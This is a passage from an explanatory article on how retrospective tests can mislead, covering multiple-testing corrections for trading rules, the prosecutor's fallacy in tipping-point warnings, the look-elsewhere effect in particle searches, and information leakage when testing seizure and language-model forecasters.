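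Real rules resemble one another, so the effective number of tries is smaller than the number of rules, as it was for overlapping search windows. The economist Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, allows for this by resampling blocks of consecutive days from the real record, which preserves calm and turbulent spells. The analyst applies every rule to the same resampled days so that similar rules still succeed and fail together. The analyst then subtracts each rule's average advantage in the real record and notes the best result in each resample, and the winning rule's real result has to beat most of these.

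In 1999, Ryan Sullivan, Allan Timmermann and White applied the method to nearly 8,000 trading rules, using a century of daily Dow Jones index values. The best rule up to 1986 remained significant after the correction, but it did not reliably beat the market over the next ten years. A null test can suggest that a past result was not luck, but it doesn't show that the pattern will continue.

Bailey and co-authors also proposed estimating the probability of backtest overfitting, which needs no artificial data. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) applies it to trading strategies that a language model invents:

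1. Cut the record into 16 blocks of time.
2. Choose eight blocks, and find the strategy with the best result in them.
3. Rank that strategy by its results in the other eight blocks.
4. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.
5. Record how often the winner falls in the lower half of the ranking.

If all the strategies are worthless, the winner should land in the lower half about half the time. If the share of times it does so is close to zero, strategies that do well in one part of the record also tend to do well in the rest.

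A low share does not guarantee a profit, because the best of several losing strategies can also rank high. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) adds that the 12,870 splits are highly correlated because they reuse the same blocks, a correlation Bailey and co-authors had not analysed closely.

Both methods need a complete list of the rules tried. The 2026 study keeps a ledger of every strategy the language model proposes and requires the number of strategies in the calculation to equal the number of trials.

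### Collapsing ecosystems and climate tipping points

Some lakes, fisheries and parts of the climate system may shift abruptly from one state to another. In theory, a system that is gradually losing stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations should grow and each measurement should resemble the previous one more closely. Researchers look for these increases in variance and autocorrelation as early warnings. The reasoning is similar to the critical-point argument for AMR.

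Climate researchers often test early warnings of tipping points on records that end in a known transition. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010), for example, describes an "excellent prediction" of the end of a warm period about 34 million years ago, from one of eight such studies of ancient climate shifts. These tests cannot produce a false alarm, because every record ends in a transition.

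Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this way of choosing records can also create the signal. They simulated a population that grows above a threshold size but dies out below it. With n individuals, births occurred at a rate Kn²/(n² + h²) and deaths at a rate en + a. The constants K, h, e and a never changed, so there was no loss of stability to detect. Even so, 266 of 1,000 simulated populations collapsed by chance.

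Before many of these 266 collapses, variance and autocorrelation rose significantly more than in identical populations that had not been selected for collapsing. The run of bad luck that led to the collapse also caused the stronger rise. To cross the threshold, a population has to take a series of steps in the same direction before the pull back to normal takes effect, and such a series raises both autocorrelation and variance near the end of the record.

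These warnings did precede collapses, but a forecaster sees a warning without knowing the outcome, and most populations that stray toward the threshold recover. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 1,000 stable populations will soon collapse by chance, and that the warning appears before 4 of those 10 collapses and in 99 of the other 990 populations. The warning is four times as common in the populations that collapse as in the rest, yet only 4 of 103 warnings, or about 4%, are correct. Confusing the share of collapses preceded by a warning (40%) with the share of warnings followed by a collapse (about 4%) is called the prosecutor's fallacy, after trials in which a rare match between a suspect and a description was treated as near-certain proof of guilt.

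This error comes from selecting the cases, as did the false drops in b-value that Marzocchi and colleagues simulated, and it occurs even when nobody tunes a window. Ending each record earlier would remove the bias in principle, but Boettiger and Hastings explain that nobody knows where the fatal run begins. The cut-off would therefore be arbitrary, and an early one could also remove a real signal.

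They had more success fitting a specific model of a system approaching a tipping point. None of the 266 chance collapses gave a false signal, because the model requires a particular kind of change, not just any increase. They warned that the bias could still affect this method.

Predicting the date of a tipping point requires even more assumptions. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) notes that such studies assume a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state disappears as conditions gradually change. A random push could instead tip a system whose conditions are not changing. According to the paper, the collapses in climate simulations may also be temporary responses rather than true jumps between two stable states. A confidence interval around a predicted date leaves out these uncertainties if it is calculated on the assumption that the model is right.

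### New particles

Physicists often search for a new particle by looking for an excess of collision events at one mass, above a smooth background from known processes. If theory does not give the mass, they have to search a range of masses, and at least one of them will usually show an excess by chance. They call this the look-elsewhere effect.

Physicists adopted the custom of requiring a "five sigma" result, which has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million of arising by chance at a given mass, partly because of this problem. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, recount Arthur Rosenfeld's 1968 estimate that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, several four-sigma flukes would appear each year, but a five-sigma fluke would appear only about once in 35 years.

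Physicists also had an early test of whether people could tell a real signal from chance by eye. A program called GAME mixed the graph of the real data with a hundred graphs simulated without any particle. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed all the others, including the real one.

Before looking at the data, physicists can now calculate how much a search raises the chance of a false detection. They can do this directly by searching simulated backgrounds, as with null catalogues, but a five-sigma result requires about ten million simulations. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, reduced that number to about a hundred.

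Their method uses a score q(m), which measures how much better the data fit a particle of mass m plus background than background alone. In the simplest case, q is the square of the number of sigmas, so five sigma means q = 25. As m changes, q rises and falls. For the highest peak to exceed a level c, q must either start above c or cross it on the way up, which gives

P(highest q > c) ≤ P(q > c at one chosen mass) + expected number of upward crossings of c.

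Crossings of a high level are too rare to count directly. But theory says how fast they become rarer as the level rises: in the simplest case, in proportion to e^(−c/2). Gross and Vitells therefore counted crossings of the low level c = 0.5 and found an average of 4.34 in 100 simulations. At c = 25 the expected number is

4.34 × e^(−(25 − 0.5)/2) ≈ 0.000021.

The probability at one chosen mass is about 0.0000006. The two terms add up to about 37 times that, so the search makes a false discovery about 37 times as likely. About one million simulations agreed closely with the formula at high levels.

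When the ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson in 2012, the excess was 5.9 sigma at the best mass and 5.1 sigma after correction for searching all masses from 110 to 600 GeV. According to Grosso and colleagues, the correction raised the probability of such an excess arising by chance by a factor of about 100. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a factor of 20 to 30 for the Higgs searches. The factor depends on the range searched and the strength of the excess, so a single figure means little without both.

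Even in particle physics, the analyst has to decide how much of the search to count. A student might correct for one graph, while the head of the laboratory might consider every graph from every experiment. Some searches correct for many graphs at once. One at the Tevatron collider near Chicago covered 5,036, using simulations that repeated the whole procedure on all of them. Nobody formally corrects for an entire laboratory, and Grosso and colleagues see the five-sigma threshold as a margin for the searching that goes uncounted.

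The shortcut would not work for AMR because it needs a score that varies smoothly and follows a known distribution when there is no signal. The C value jumps from one circle to the next, and its distribution depends on clustering. Grosso and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with machine-learning searches, where a flexible model in effect searches everywhere at once and may need retraining on every simulation.

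### When the forecaster already has the answer

Besides tuning, a retrospective test can go wrong when the forecast contains information from after its supposed date. Comparison with null catalogues will not reveal this leak, because a model that has learned the outcomes really does score better than chance. It will beat simulations with random outcomes and so appear to have forecasting skill.

Seizure forecasting has had this problem too. The usual filters for extracting brain cycles also use measurements made after the time of the forecast. *Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles* reran forecasts using only earlier data. The median score for hourly forecasts fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and daily forecasts no longer did better than chance.

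Language models are especially hard to test on past questions because later information can leak into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens. A model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff. A search engine limited to old pages may return some that have since been updated, or rank pages by what became important later. For example, a search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about US politics, although the date became politically important only in 2021.

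The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 test includes the question as already settled, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection and at least 10% in another. On a third collection, written from news reports after the events, even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy.

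Testers can avoid this error by removing the later information or by asking about events that have not happened yet. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a past question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

Selection can still mislead after that. Suppose ten models each pick a side at random in an evenly matched election and base all their other political forecasts on that guess. At least one will almost certainly be right about the election, and it may top the ranking because of that guess. Simulated outcomes can show how well the best of ten would do by luck, provided each simulated election result affects all the related questions. If the simulation treats the questions as independent, it has the same flaw as a Poisson catalogue. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods.

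### Where earthquakes differ

Earthquake forecasters usually have fewer events and slower feedback than researchers who predict seizures or study particle collisions. The 42 mainshocks in the study by Hardebeck and colleagues occurred in California and Nevada over 56 years. The patient in the 2004 EEG study would have 42 seizures in three weeks at the rate recorded, so it is practical to tune a method on one part of a recording and test it on the next, although a result from one patient may not apply to another. Physicists can collect more collisions, and the ATLAS and CMS experiments detected the Higgs boson separately.

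Traders get results every day, but a trading rule's failure on new data does not prove that the original pattern was spurious. If enough people use a profitable rule, prices may adjust until the profit disappears. Earthquakes do not respond to forecasts, so a failed forward test of an earthquake forecast is easier to interpret.

The null models also differ in quality. Physicists can calculate much of their background from a well-tested theory and check it at masses where they expect no new particle. Seizure and trading researchers can rearrange real recordings or prices without having to explain how the brain or the market works, but they have to decide which patterns to keep. A short record can also allow too few rearrangements. Four seizures have only three gaps between them, which can be put in six orders, too few to reach a p-value of 0.05. ETAS lies somewhere between these cases because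 it describes triggering well, but researchers still dispute its settings and the foreshocks it should produce.

Large climate shifts are harder to study than earthquakes because they are rarer, it can take centuries to learn whether a forecast was right, and researchers do not agree on what kind of transition to simulate. Ecologists, by contrast, can run repeated experiments on small populations and whole lakes. Boettiger and Hastings recommend this because the results include the systems that did not collapse. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that outside such experiments, most studies of ecological tipping points rely on models, partly because few records are long enough and good enough.
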